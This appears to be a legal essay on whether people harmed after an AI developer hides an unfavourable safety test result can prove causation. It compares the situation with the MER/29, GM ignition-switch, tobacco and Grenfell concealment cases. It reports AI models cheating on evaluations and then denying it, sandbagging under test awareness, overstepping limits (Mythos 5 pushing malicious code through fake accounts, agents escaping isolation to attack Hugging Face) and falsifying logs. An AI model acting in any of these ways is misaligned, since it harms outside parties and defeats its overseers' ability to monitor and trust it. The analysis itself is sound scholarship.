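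The developer should be able to rebut the presumption, even though *Hollis* gave Dow no such opportunity, because agencies sometimes do nothing. Proof that the regulator had no legal power to act should be enough. So should records showing that the same officials had seen a similar failure rate in another model and left it alone, or that they normally took two months to review a report when the attack came within a week. If the agency later learned the truth and still did nothing while the danger continued, that should also count heavily. An expert's opinion that the agency was timid should not be enough. Neither should testimony from the developer's staff that they expected no reaction, because the fact that someone at the company changed the number suggests they thought the true one would matter.

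## How courts dealt with hidden test results in earlier product cases

Long before AI, companies hid test results showing that their products were dangerous. Most of the people they hurt sued over the product itself, a missing warning, or a false statement that they or their doctors had believed, so they did not have to prove what a regulator would have done if it had known the results. Concealment mattered mainly because it showed what the company knew and increased what it had to pay.

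| Product | What the company knew | Who did not get the truth | What claimants had to prove | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MER/29, a cholesterol drug | It damaged the eyes of test animals | The FDA, doctors and patients | Negligence, a missing warning or a doctor's reliance | $425,000 for one patient |
| General Motors' ignition switch | It could turn off the airbags | The car safety regulator and buyers | That the switch caused the crash | $594.5 million from a fund, but defeats in court |
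| Cigarettes in Florida | Smoking was harmful and addictive | The public | That the smoker relied on a misleading statement | An appeal court threw out a $6.4 million judgment |
| Cladding on Grenfell Tower | Some panels burned violently | Certifiers and builders | Nothing, because a public inquiry examined the case | Findings of fact, no damages |

### False animal data for MER/29

Richardson-Merrell began testing MER/29 in 1957, and every female rat on a high dose died in the first test. According to the California Court of Appeal in *Toole v. Richardson-Merrell Inc.* (1967), a senior scientist later ordered a technician to falsify the chart of a test on monkeys. The technician extended the records of monkeys that were already dead and added a monkey that had never been in the test.

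The company sent the chart to the FDA in July 1959 with its application to sell the drug. When the FDA asked for more studies, the company falsely replied that its rats and monkeys had shown no blood changes. It then found cloudy eyes in 25 of the 36 rats in a long-term test and withheld that result too. The FDA approved the drug in April 1960.

About 400,000 people took MER/29, and there were 490 reported cases of cataracts. Allen Toole, who was 43, lost the lenses of both eyes. A jury awarded him $175,000 in compensation and $500,000 in punitive damages. He agreed to reduce the punitive damages to $250,000 to avoid a new trial on them.

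The company asked the judge to tell jurors that its incomplete reports to the FDA could make it liable only if they were a proximate cause of the injuries. Jurors would then have had to consider how the FDA would have responded to complete reports. The judge refused, and the appeal court agreed, because Toole could also prove negligence by showing that the company kept promoting the drug without a warning after it knew of the danger. For the fraud claim, it was enough that his doctor had relied on the company's brochures and salesmen. The court therefore did not have to decide whether the lies to the FDA had caused the cataracts.

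The judgment could still help the hospital's patients prove breach. Toole was not suing under the federal reporting statute, but the court held that violating it raised a presumption of negligence. The company objected that the reporting rules concern raw data that only FDA scientists can understand, but the court answered that they protect the public just as the labelling rules do. It also refused to let a company submit only the tests it considered adequate, because the company could then pick the favourable ones. Patients could cite this against a developer that had to report all its results but submitted only those from easy trials.

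The developer would reply that in *Randi W.*, a higher court later read a reporting statute much more narrowly. *Toole* also came 34 years before *Buckman*, which might now bar a negligence claim based on a lie to a federal agency.

The MER/29 case also provides unusually good evidence of how a regulator responds when it learns of hidden test results. In November 1961 the FDA knew that some patients had developed cataracts, but the company was still hiding its worst animal results. Officials wanted the drug withdrawn, then agreed to leave it on the market with a strong warning. In April 1962 they made an unannounced visit and took the company's animal records. The company then asked to withdraw the drug, and the FDA suspended it on 22 May.

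The FDA knew about injured patients both times, and the main change was the animal data, so the usual doubt about a regulator's action after a disaster is weaker here. The comparison is imperfect because the company heard of another case in between, a six-year-old boy, and requested the withdrawal itself. But a claimant who had needed to prove how the FDA would have responded could have used the comparison to make a strong case.

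### General Motors and the 15 deaths

General Motors' ignition switch failed its tests before any customer bought a car containing it. GM had specified a minimum force for turning the key out of the "Run" position, and an early version of the switch repeatedly tested "Not OK" in 2001 and early 2002. The engineer in charge called it "the switch from hell" and approved it anyway. If the key slipped out of "Run" while the car was moving, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags might not inflate in a crash. GM rejected a change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car.

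GM signed a deferred prosecution agreement, as Boeing later did. In the agreement, which is attached to the Justice Department's *United States of America v. $900,000,000 in United States Currency* (2015), GM admitted that some of its staff knew by the spring of 2012 that the ignition switch could disable airbags in fatal crashes. The company had to tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration within five working days of identifying a safety defect, but it took about 20 months. The Justice Department's *U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges* adds that supervisors and company lawyers also knew. GM forfeited $900 million. Prosecutors charged it with wire fraud and a scheme to conceal the defect because failing to report a defect was not itself a crime.

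GM acknowledged 15 deaths, and only the last came after the spring of 2012, so a prompt report that spring could have prevented at most that one. The families of the other 14 victims would have had to argue that GM should have recognised the danger years earlier, when its engineers decided that a car switching itself off was not a safety problem. A claim that the switch itself was defective could cover all 15 deaths.

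GM's compensation fund used that simpler approach. Its administrator, the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg, paid $594.5 million for 124 deaths and 275 injuries, according to CNNMoney (2015). Claimants had to show that the switch was the proximate cause of the accident, but they did not have to prove what the safety regulator would have done. The fund's instructions, reproduced by The Legal Examiner, suggested police reports, photographs and data from the car's event recorder as evidence. The fund paid nothing if the airbag had inflated, because Feinberg would not treat the accident as an ignition switch problem, Fortune (2014) reported.

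In 74 percent of the deaths the fund accepted, people in the car were partly responsible, for example because they had been speeding or drunk, but the fund did not reduce any award for that. It still rejected 91 percent of the 4,343 claims filed (Fortune, 2015), including 349 for deaths. Even with wrecked cars to examine, people disagreed about how many deaths the switch had caused. GM acknowledged 15, the fund accepted 124, and CBS News' *GM To Pay $900M To Settle Criminal Case Over Ignition Switches* linked the defect to at least 169.

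Victims who went to court did worse. Of the first six test cases in the federal litigation, GM won the only one that reached trial, according to SDNY Blog. In another test case, in July 2017, a jury decided that the switch had not caused the driver's crash, though one juror told Law360 (2017), "I felt for the plaintiff." A judge dismissed two more test cases at the end of that year, although Stempel (2018) reports that GM had by then settled with more than 1,700 claimants. GM's admission that it had deceived its regulator probably encouraged it to settle, but plaintiffs who went to trial still had to prove that the switch had caused their harm.

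### Tobacco and the smoker who had to rely on something

In the Florida tobacco cases, claimants sued cigarette companies over the concealment itself. A class-action jury found that the companies had concealed what they knew about the health effects and addictiveness of smoking. Individual smokers could later use that finding, but each had to prove that the concealment had affected them.

John Price smoked several packs a day for most of his adult life and died of a lung disease. Linda Prentice continued his lawsuit against R.J. Reynolds, and a jury set the damages at $6.4 million and found Price 60 percent responsible. For negligence alone, the company would have owed 40 percent, or $2.56 million. Because the jury also found that the company had joined a conspiracy to conceal, which is an intentional wrong, it owed the full amount, $3.84 million more.

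An appeal court threw out the judgment, and in 2022 the Florida Supreme Court agreed in *Prentice v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Company* that the jury instructions had been wrong. It held that a smoker must have relied on a statement by one of the companies or their co-conspirators, and that silence isn't enough. The statement must have given the smoker a false belief about cigarettes that led to the injury. Half-truths count, though, and the smoker can point to a whole category of advertisements.

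Prentice had argued that the court should ask whether Price would have behaved differently if he had known the truth. The Florida court thought this would make companies liable for failing to correct mistaken beliefs they had not caused, and would invite "pure speculation" about whether a smoker would have heard and believed a fuller disclosure. In the terms used for the hospital case, the Florida court asked what would have happened if the defendant had said nothing instead of lying, whereas the court in *Vivendi* asked what would have happened if the defendant had told the truth.

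Justice Labarga, dissenting, would have let jurors infer reliance from decades of misleading advertising. Price had testified that the advertisements made smoking "look like the thing to do". The majority replied that it was deciding only what a smoker must prove and not how a smoker could prove it. Three months later the Eleventh Circuit (2022) described *Prentice* as requiring reliance on "one or more specific statements", a stricter requirement than the Florida court wrote.

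The hospital's patients never saw the "1 in 100" figure, so they could not win this kind of fraud claim by showing that they had believed it themselves. Toole had not read the false animal data either, but his doctor, who was acting for him, had believed the company's salesmen. A regulator does not act for individual patients. The patients' best answer is *Randi W.*, where it was enough that someone else had relied on the misleading letters. They could also argue that an AI developer may have a statutory duty to disclose what it knows, while the tobacco companies had no general duty to do so.

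### Grenfell and the certificate in the middle

People sometimes rely on a company's tests indirectly, through a certifier. In 2004 Arconic tested the type of cladding panel that builders later put on Grenfell Tower in London. According to Inside Housing, panels riveted to a frame earned a B grade on the European scale, but panels bent into hanging trays burned too violently to earn any grade. Arconic called this a "rogue result" and did no further tests to confirm it. In June 2017 a fire spread rapidly over the tower's cladding, and 72 people died.

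The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report, published in 2024, found that makers of cladding and insulation had withheld or manipulated fire tests. The cladding panels had a certificate from the British Board of Agrément, which assesses building products. According to the inquiry, the cladding contractor passed the certificate on to the main contractor and the architects. But a public inquiry cannot award damages or decide who is liable, so these findings are not a precedent on causation.

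A damages claim based on the hidden test would have depended on a causal chain much like the one in the hospital patients' claims. Claimants would have had to show that, if the result had been disclosed, the certifier would have changed the certificate and someone on the project would have read it and chosen a different panel. The firms passed the certificate along, but that does not show that anyone read the part about fire. A claim about the panels themselves would involve a much shorter chain, because the inquiry concluded that the tower's external walls did not adequately resist the spread of fire.

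An AI developer could do what Arconic did by reporting how its model performs behind a strict filter and omitting how it performs without one, even though customers can use it both ways. If an auditor then certified the model, the patients would have to prove what the auditor would have done if it had seen the omitted results, and then how the certificate's readers would have responded.

### Where concealment helped claimants

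Evidence of concealment helped plaintiffs most in winning punitive damages. In Toole's case, the jury could award them if the company had acted in reckless disregard of the danger. The company argued that the wrongdoers were too junior for their conduct to justify punitive damages. The appeal court found enough evidence that senior managers knew of the wrongdoing, pointing to a memo in which a vice president conceded that "the full body of company knowledge" had not gone to the FDA. An AI developer might make the same argument about the employee who changed "12" to "1", and the patients would then need evidence, such as a similar memo, that senior managers knew.

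Punitive damages are not automatic, though. In *Roginsky*, another MER/29 case, the federal appeals court in New York overturned a punitive award against the same company for the same conduct because it thought the evidence too weak. Criminal fines over the false statements came to $80,000, less than a fifth of what Toole won.

Lies to a regulator can support punitive damages even if nobody proves how the regulator would have responded. In a lawsuit over Roundup, a California appeal court let jurors hear that a laboratory had faked tests on which the Environmental Protection Agency based its approval. According to the law firm Severson & Werson, this evidence was relevant because Monsanto knew about the false data, which helped to prove malice. The court also held that federal law did not displace the claim about missing warnings. The US Supreme Court has since rejected that view in *Durnell*,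 and evidence of malice does not help a victim who has no valid claim for compensation.

Concealment can also allow an old claim to proceed. Florida has a statute of repose for fraud, an absolute deadline that can expire before a victim discovers the wrong. In *Hess v. Philip Morris USA* (2015), the Florida Supreme Court allowed a claim even though the jury had found no evidence that the smoker relied on the concealment during the 12 years before the lawsuit.

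Companies have also lost legal protection because they hid information. Drug makers can avoid strict liability, which does not require proof of fault, if they prepare a drug properly and give proper warnings. The court in *Toole* denied Richardson-Merrell this protection, partly because the FDA had approved MER/29 without knowing the facts. It said the truth would have allowed "a more critical analysis", but did not say the FDA would have refused approval. In *D'Agostino*, by contrast, it was not enough that the truth could have influenced the agency.

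GM lost a more valuable protection, which dated from the old company's bankruptcy in 2009. The old company sold its business to a new one, and the court order approving the sale shielded the buyer from many earlier claims. The bankruptcy court found that the old company knew of the switch claims or could have discovered them, and so should have notified the owners directly, but it thought notice would have made no difference to most of them (*In re Motors Liquidation Co*, 2016). The federal appeals court in New York disagreed. According to Dechert's *General Motors*, it could not say "with fair assurance" that the sale would have ended the same way if the old company had disclosed the defect. The order therefore could not stop these owners from suing the new company.

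The GM decision is a counterexample to the usual pattern because the court considered what would have happened if the company had told the truth, and resolved its doubt against the company's side. The Boeing ruling, which rested on uncontradicted evidence, is another. But the GM decision only let the victims sue, and they still had to prove that the switch caused their crashes. An AI developer with immunity under a plan like Ball's could lose that immunity on similar reasoning.

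### How often claimants win

Proving a defect or a missing warning is easier than proving a regulator's response, but still hard. Bernstein (2020), in *(Almost) No Bad Drugs*, argues that American drug makers have near-total immunity from product liability, and names causation as one of the obstacles. Bernstein finds that very few court decisions have let a claim about a drug's design or warnings reach a jury, relative to the number of prescription drugs on the market.

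The comparison is a poor measure of the chances of a claimant with strong evidence, since many drugs have presumably never harmed enough people to cause a lawsuit, and settlements don't count as wins. But it is a good reason to treat Toole's victory as exceptional, especially since few companies have fabricated a monkey in their test results, as the defendant in that case did.

GM reached a $120 million settlement with uninjured owners who said that the ignition switch had lowered the value of their cars. The settlement won preliminary approval, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *GM Ignition Switch Settlement with Vehicle Owners Wins U.S. Court Approval*. Businesses that paid for an AI model with worse safeguards than the developer had reported might make a similar claim. The hospital's patients could not, because they bought nothing from the developer.

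### What carries over to AI

An AI developer's internal records can show what it knew, much as the falsified chart did at Richardson-Merrell. A developer that advertised strong safeguards after seeing them fail 12 times in 100 would be in a position similar to that of the salesmen who called MER/29 a "proven drug".

Physical evidence is much harder to find in AI cases than in these product cases. An investigator can take the switch out of a wrecked car and measure the force needed to turn it, and an inflated airbag was enough for GM's fund to reject a claim. Toole's cataracts came with hair loss and inflamed skin, which together pointed to the drug, and the company didn't challenge the evidence behind his compensation. After a cyberattack, an investigator may learn from the hospital's damaged systems how the attacker got in, but probably not whether a model wrote the code, because an attack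 carried out with a model's help may look just like one carried out without it.

Proof that the safeguards fail 12 times in 100 doesn't show that they failed for this attacker. To show that, the patients need records of what the attacker asked and what the model answered. The developer may have those records if the attacker used its service, but not if the attacker ran a downloaded copy.

A model is easier to examine than a car in one respect, because a developer can keep an exact copy and let investigators test it thousands of times. This helps only if the developer also kept the filters used with the model on the day of the attack. Even then, the tests would mostly confirm the figure the developer had hidden.

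The hospital's patients most resemble the pedestrians hit by GM's cars. GM's fund accepted pedestrians' claims if the switch had caused the accident, even though they had not bought a car or relied on anything GM said about it. A claim about weak safeguards would likewise not require the patients to have relied on the false report. But the GM accidents did not depend on a criminal's actions, whereas the patients would have to show that the weak safeguards made a difference to someone who was already determined to attack.

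## Whether the AI test result would have changed the outcome

The hospital attacker's role is the last causation problem the patients face. A court must first decide what a regulator would have learned from a result of "12 in 100", and AI tests are harder to interpret than a fire test on a cladding panel. The later steps in the causal chain also vary with the kind of harm. The hardest step to establish is different when a chatbot harms its own user, when a criminal uses a model as a tool, and when a group of AI agents breaks into a company.

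### What a failure rate would have told officials

The developer would struggle to argue that 12 failures in 100 trials were bad luck. If the safeguards' true failure rate were 5 percent, the limit in the developer's imagined framework, 100 independent trials would produce 12 or more failures only about 0.4 percent of the time. Seven failures would be much easier to explain away, because the same rate produces seven or more in about 23 percent of such runs. A developer that hid a result just over its limit could plausibly argue that officials would only have asked for a second run.

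The trials may not have been independent, though. If all 12 failures came from variations on one trick, the developer might have fixed them with one patch, and a regulator might have asked for nothing more.

Attackers can also try repeatedly. At a failure rate of 12 percent, someone who makes 20 independent attempts has a 92 percent chance of getting through at least once, compared with 18 percent at a failure rate of 1 percent. But even at the lower rate, someone who makes 200 attempts has an 87 percent chance. This is a problem for the patients' third link, that the regulator's action would have removed the danger. The regulator did nothing when it read "1 in 100", so it might have accepted a repair that brought the real rate down to 1 in 100, and a persistent attacker would probably have gotten past the repaired system too. The patients therefore need to know how many attempts this attacker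 made and whether the developer would have blocked the account partway through.

Tests of what a model can do have other weaknesses. All five frontier models that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested on cyber tasks cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). A model that cheats can score well without having the skill in question, so an alarming score may overstate the danger. A score can also understate the danger. METR (2026), which evaluates frontier models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's capabilities from those tasks alone.

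Developers can also blame a bad result on a faulty test. AISI accidentally made one cyber evaluation impossible to solve, and the model kept cheating, eventually trying to reach AISI's own systems from outside. The mistake meant the model could not succeed honestly, but it doesn't explain why the model ignored its limits.

A similar argument has already come up outside court. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a critic alleges that Anthropic told Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best understood as misconfiguration, not misaligned goals, and later backed away from that explanation. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic's chief executive agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. An official who received a bad result with an innocent explanation might have waited to act.

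### Models that suspect a test

Some models now reason about whether they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of test cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as its developer intends. METR (2026) had already warned in March that such awareness may weaken the results of alignment tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

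The possibility that a model behaves well because it suspects a test weakens reassuring results far more than alarming ones. Suppose that a dangerous model misbehaves in only 20 percent of tests, because it usually suspects that it is being tested, and that a safe model misbehaves in 2 percent. One bad result multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by ten, while one clean result lowers them by less than a fifth. A developer that reported ten clean results and hid one bad result would therefore have hidden the most informative of the eleven results.

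Conversely, a model may misbehave because it thinks the test is a game. AISI (2026) reports that during its own cyber tests in July 2026, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. Nobody was harmed. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that doing so would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

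That advice is good, but it dates from October 2026. A court has to ask how officials would have interpreted a result when they should have received it, and a year earlier they might have accepted the excuse. Even now, experts disagree on how to read the evidence. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the reason was better training or awareness of the test.

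This dispute affects the patients' main evidence less, since that evidence comes from a test of safeguards against a human attacker. But a model that suspects it is being tested might refuse more often than usual, in which case the figure of 12 in 100 would be too low.

### What changed when reviewers saw withheld examples

One review provides some evidence of how experts react to facts missing from a public report. Anthropic claimed in its Risk Report that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, three METR researchers (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) read the internal version of the report, which contained examples that the public version left out. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.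 They still agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training.

Anthropic showed METR the examples, so this was not concealment. But it illustrates how a withheld fact can change an expert's view of one safeguard without changing the overall conclusion. If a regulator had reacted the same way, the hidden fact would have been important but would not have changed the regulator's decision, and the claim would fail under the reasoning in *D'Agostino*. The patients could reply that a regulator doesn't have to expect a catastrophe before it asks for better monitoring. They could add that limited capability will stop being reassuring as models improve.

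The review also shows how much a reviewer depends on the developer. Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight. They based it solely on Anthropic's own report, so they could not have noticed a result that the company had left out. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

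METR had much more access for a second review, which examined whether AI was speeding up AI research. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), explains that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain. If specialists with private data can't settle whether a model crossed a threshold, a jury can hardly be sure that an official would have thought it had.

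Thresholds also change, as when Anthropic revised those for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons between one risk report and the next. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, sees a more basic problem with measurement. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to do well on the tests.

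These disputes weaken the patients' case most when the hidden result was itself a judgement, such as "we have probably crossed our threshold", and much less when it was a count, such as 12 failures when the developer had promised no more than 5. The patients should therefore base their case on the count as far as they can.

### Whether the attacker had another model

In the invented chain, the first three links together have a probability of 0.58. For the whole chain to exceed one half, the fourth link needs a probability of about 0.87, so the chance that the attacker would have hurt the patients some other way can be no more than about 13 percent. If there was a 40 percent chance that the attacker would have switched to another model, and the substitute would have worked half the time, the chance of harm by that route alone is 20 percent, which is over the limit.

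A developer can easily show that rival models have faults. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents built on both companies' models took unauthorised actions online during a British evaluation. Järviniemi and colleagues found results similar to those for Mythos 5 in other companies' models. But a model that oversteps its instructions will not necessarily comply with a criminal's requests, so this evidence is weaker than it looks. The developer would need to show that a particular rival model was capable enough on the day of the attack, that the attacker could have accessed it, and that its safeguards would have failed against the same requests.

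Open models avoid the last two difficulties, because anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. But they lag months behind the best closed models, so a case over a hidden result would be stronger if the ability in question was only weeks old than if it was already widespread. For the same reason, the patients' case weakens with every month between the false report and the attack.

The patients could also argue that an attacker who had to start again with another model might have chosen a different hospital or arrived after this one had updated its systems. That matters because the but-for test concerns only these patients' injuries. They could add that a regulator that had read "12 in 100" might have checked rival models for the same weakness. Both arguments are reasonable, but they need evidence about what this attacker wanted. An attacker with a grudge against the hospital would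 probably have come back, while one scanning for easy targets might not have.

### Whether a crime or an unplanned act cuts off liability

Even if the patients prove all four links, the developer can still argue that the attacker's crime was an intervening cause. Where a model acts without anyone's instruction, the developer might make the same argument about the model's unplanned act.

California law rules out the simplest version of the second argument. AB 316 prevents a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomy as a standalone defence (Yao, 2026, *Acting with AI*). The company can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what happened. Developers can't predict which sequence of actions an agent will choose, and if the law required them to foresee the exact mechanism, almost no harm caused by an agent would count as foreseeable. Some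 scholars would ask only whether the general class of failure was foreseeable. Yao agrees that this test helps establish a duty of care but objects that it doesn't settle how to divide responsibility between a user and a developer.

A hidden test result considerably weakens that objection. The user never saw the record showing that this particular model misbehaved in, say, 12 of 100 attempts at a given kind of task, which is much more specific than a general warning that models sometimes misbehave. If the sole purpose of the test was to find out whether criminals could get past the safeguards, a crime by someone who got past them is the danger the developer was supposed to guard against, so it makes little sense for that crime to end the developer's liability.

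Whether the test measured the kind of harm that occurred still matters. If the developer had tested whether the model would write malicious code on request, the result would be little evidence of whether agents might attack a company unprompted.

Tying foreseeability to test results could discourage testing. Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that the companies best able to foresee harmful AI behaviour currently have the least incentive to look for it. On this view, a developer that tests honestly creates evidence against itself, while one that never tests can claim it did not foresee the harm. Courts partly address this problem by also asking what a company should have known. Rane would go further and presume that AI behaves unpredictably, letting a developer rebut such presumptions by publishing full analyses of its model and having independent testers examine it in realistic use.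 In litigation over a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, the company failed to persuade the jury with its argument that the driver should have intervened. Rane sees this as part of an emerging pattern.

Foreseeability also makes causation harder for the patients to prove. The more widely officials already know about a danger, the easier it is to foresee, but the less one more test result would have told them. After the incidents of July 2026, no developer can credibly call unauthorised attacks by agents unimaginable, but a regulator that had read about several of them might not have changed course over one more. A hidden result therefore helps a claimant most when it reveals something specific about this model that the public incidents did not.

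### Three kinds of harm, link by link

The table assumes in each case that the developer hid a test result that pointed to the harm.

| Question | Chatbot user | Criminal misuse | Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would a regulator have received and understood the result? | Often not, because laws on catastrophic risk leave out harm to one person | Yes, where the law requires reports on cyberattack tests | Doubtful, because the main model was internal and experts dispute such results |
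| Would it have acted in time? | Only if it had power over ordinary chatbots | Possibly in the EU, not in California | Very unlikely, because the attack began within days |
| Would its action have removed the danger? | Probably, if the developer changed the model for everyone | Less likely against a persistent attacker | Yes, if it had stopped the experiment |
| Would the harm then not have occurred? | Disputed, because such injuries have several causes | Doubtful, because the attacker may have had a substitute | Very likely, because no outsider was planning the attack |
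| Whose act might cut off liability? | The user's | The attacker's | The agents' |

### A user injured by a chatbot

The best-known chatbot case is about too little testing, not a hidden result. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege that ChatGPT encouraged him. They also allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week to release its GPT-4o model ahead of Google. OpenAI has denied causing his death. Several later suits against the company make similar allegations about testing.

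To prove that shortened testing caused the harm, the parents would first have to show that longer tests would have exposed the weakness that affected their son, which may appear only after weeks of conversation. They would then have to show that OpenAI would have fixed it. If OpenAI had instead hidden a test result, the parents would not have to prove the first step, because the company would already have found the weakness.

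The weakest part of a chatbot user's concealment claim is showing that the regulator would have acted on the test result. SB 53's disclosure rules concern mass harm in a single incident. A test showing that a chatbot encouraged vulnerable users to harm themselves might point to hundreds of deaths, but they would happen one at a time, so the law would probably not have required the developer to disclose the result. To prove that the regulator would have acted, the family of a user who died would need a rule or written agency policy, dated before the death, that treated such a result as a reason to act.

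The families avoid this link by suing over the product. They then have to prove that a safer chatbot would have prevented the injury. The evidence for this is unusually good because the conversations survive. Yao uses the pleadings in another case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, to construct a scenario in which a companion chatbot gradually drifts into encouraging self-harm without any instruction from the user. Yao treats the chat log as the main evidence of where the conversation went wrong.

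An expert could run the same log through a version of the model with stronger safeguards to see how it would have answered when the conversation turned dangerous. But the user might have replied differently to the safer answer, so the replay becomes guesswork after the first changed answer. Evidence of what the user would have done next would have to come from medical records and the user's messages to other people.

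### Crimes committed with a model

In criminal misuse cases, the hardest part of causation to prove is what the attacker would have done without the developer's model, at least where the regulator had power to act. Files on the attacker's devices could be even more useful evidence than the developer's log of the requests. If they showed that the attacker had first tried two other models and given up on both, the developer could no longer argue very convincingly that the attacker would have used a substitute. Without such evidence, experts could send the same requests to rival models in the versions that existed on the day of the attack, if the rivals had kept copies.

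The patients must also show that the safeguard in the hidden test was the one that failed, and that it was running at the time. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic first deployed models with filters against bioweapon requests in May 2025, but disclosed in August 2026 that it had not run them on its contractors' conversations for the first eleven months. If the hospital's attacker had come in through a gap like that, neither the filter's failure rate nor the lie about it would have mattered, and the patients would have a different complaint, about the gap.

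### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The attackers that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were all AI agents in a cybersecurity test that OpenAI was running. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored.

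The investigation did not examine whether OpenAI had hidden a test result, and the company reported the breach to the EU's AI Office. But the facts show how a concealment claim would fare against a developer that had hidden the warning signs of a similar attack.

Such signs existed. Greenblatt (2026) notes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI has described agents using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. That makes further communication between agents foreseeable, and an attack on another company somewhat less so. The incident in May in which OpenAI's agents flooded a software registry makes such an attack more foreseeable, because it affected outsiders. OpenAI had also taken part in METR's pilot study of the danger from agents inside AI companies, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). California's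 lawsuit alleges that the intrusion was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

The final link is stronger here than in the hospital case because no criminal was waiting to try another model if OpenAI had stopped the experiment. OpenAI could perhaps argue that a different model in the same experiment would have done the same, since GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. But Greenblatt puts Sol's share at roughly 5 percent of the activity. That doesn't prove that Sol alone would have done nothing. However, Wijk and colleagues found that the agents together reached milestones they could not have reached separately, so removing most of them would probably have mattered.

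The records are extensive but imperfect. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, too many to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. Some of the communication was missing. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had falsified small parts of the record, although the falsifications were easy to notice. A court that assumes a log is reliable could be wrong, and the problem may grow. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

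Investigators can partly make up for this by repeating the events. According to The Decoder, METR called after the incident for independent researchers to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Investigators could also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. This would be far better evidence of why the agents attacked than anyone could produce about a human criminal's motives.

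None of this evidence would show what a regulator would have done, which is the weakest link in this kind of case. The agents set up their main message board on 8 July and began the attack on 11 July, so a regulator that learned of the danger when the test started would have had three days to act. To act in time, it would have needed the warning signs from May and legal power over a model that OpenAI was still using only internally. The records that could prove this link are a dated account of what the company knew between May and July and an earlier agency order to stop a comparable internal test. As of December 2026, the first may be in OpenAI's files, but no California agency has the power to issue the second, and the European Commission may not have that power before a model reaches the market.

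## Liability that does not depend on the regulator's response

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face intrusion and similar incidents. The state does not have to prove what a regulator would have done if it had been better informed. Several other kinds of claim also avoid that question, but each requires proof of something else, and some do not compensate injured people.

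| Route | Who can sue | What they must still prove | What they can win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless release or defective model | Injured people | Better safeguards would have prevented this injury | Damages |
| Abnormally dangerous activity | Injured people | The activity qualifies and caused this harm | Damages without proof of carelessness |
| Deception | State and federal authorities | The statements were likely to mislead | Court orders and, under state law, penalties |
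| Public nuisance | Mainly public authorities | The conduct unreasonably interferes with a right the public shares | An order to end or repair the harm |
| Lost informed choice (proposed) | People who used the product | The maker hid an important risk and the feared harm followed | Damages for distress |

### Suing over the model itself

The hospital's patients could sue the developer for releasing a model with weak safeguards, and use the hidden "12 in 100" only to show what the developer knew. They would have to prove that reasonable safeguards would have stopped this attacker and that the attacker would not have succeeded some other way. If repairing the safeguards would have worked as reliably as the regulator's action in the invented chain, the probability that both are true is 0.68, and the patients would recover $10 million. The probability is the same when a court presumes that the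 regulator would have acted.

If a court treats the model as a product, the patients could also claim that its design was defective. California has let bystanders bring such claims since *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), so it wouldn't matter that the patients bought nothing. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once they show that the design caused their injuries, the developer must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. The patients would still have to address the possibility that the attacker could have used a substitute for the model.

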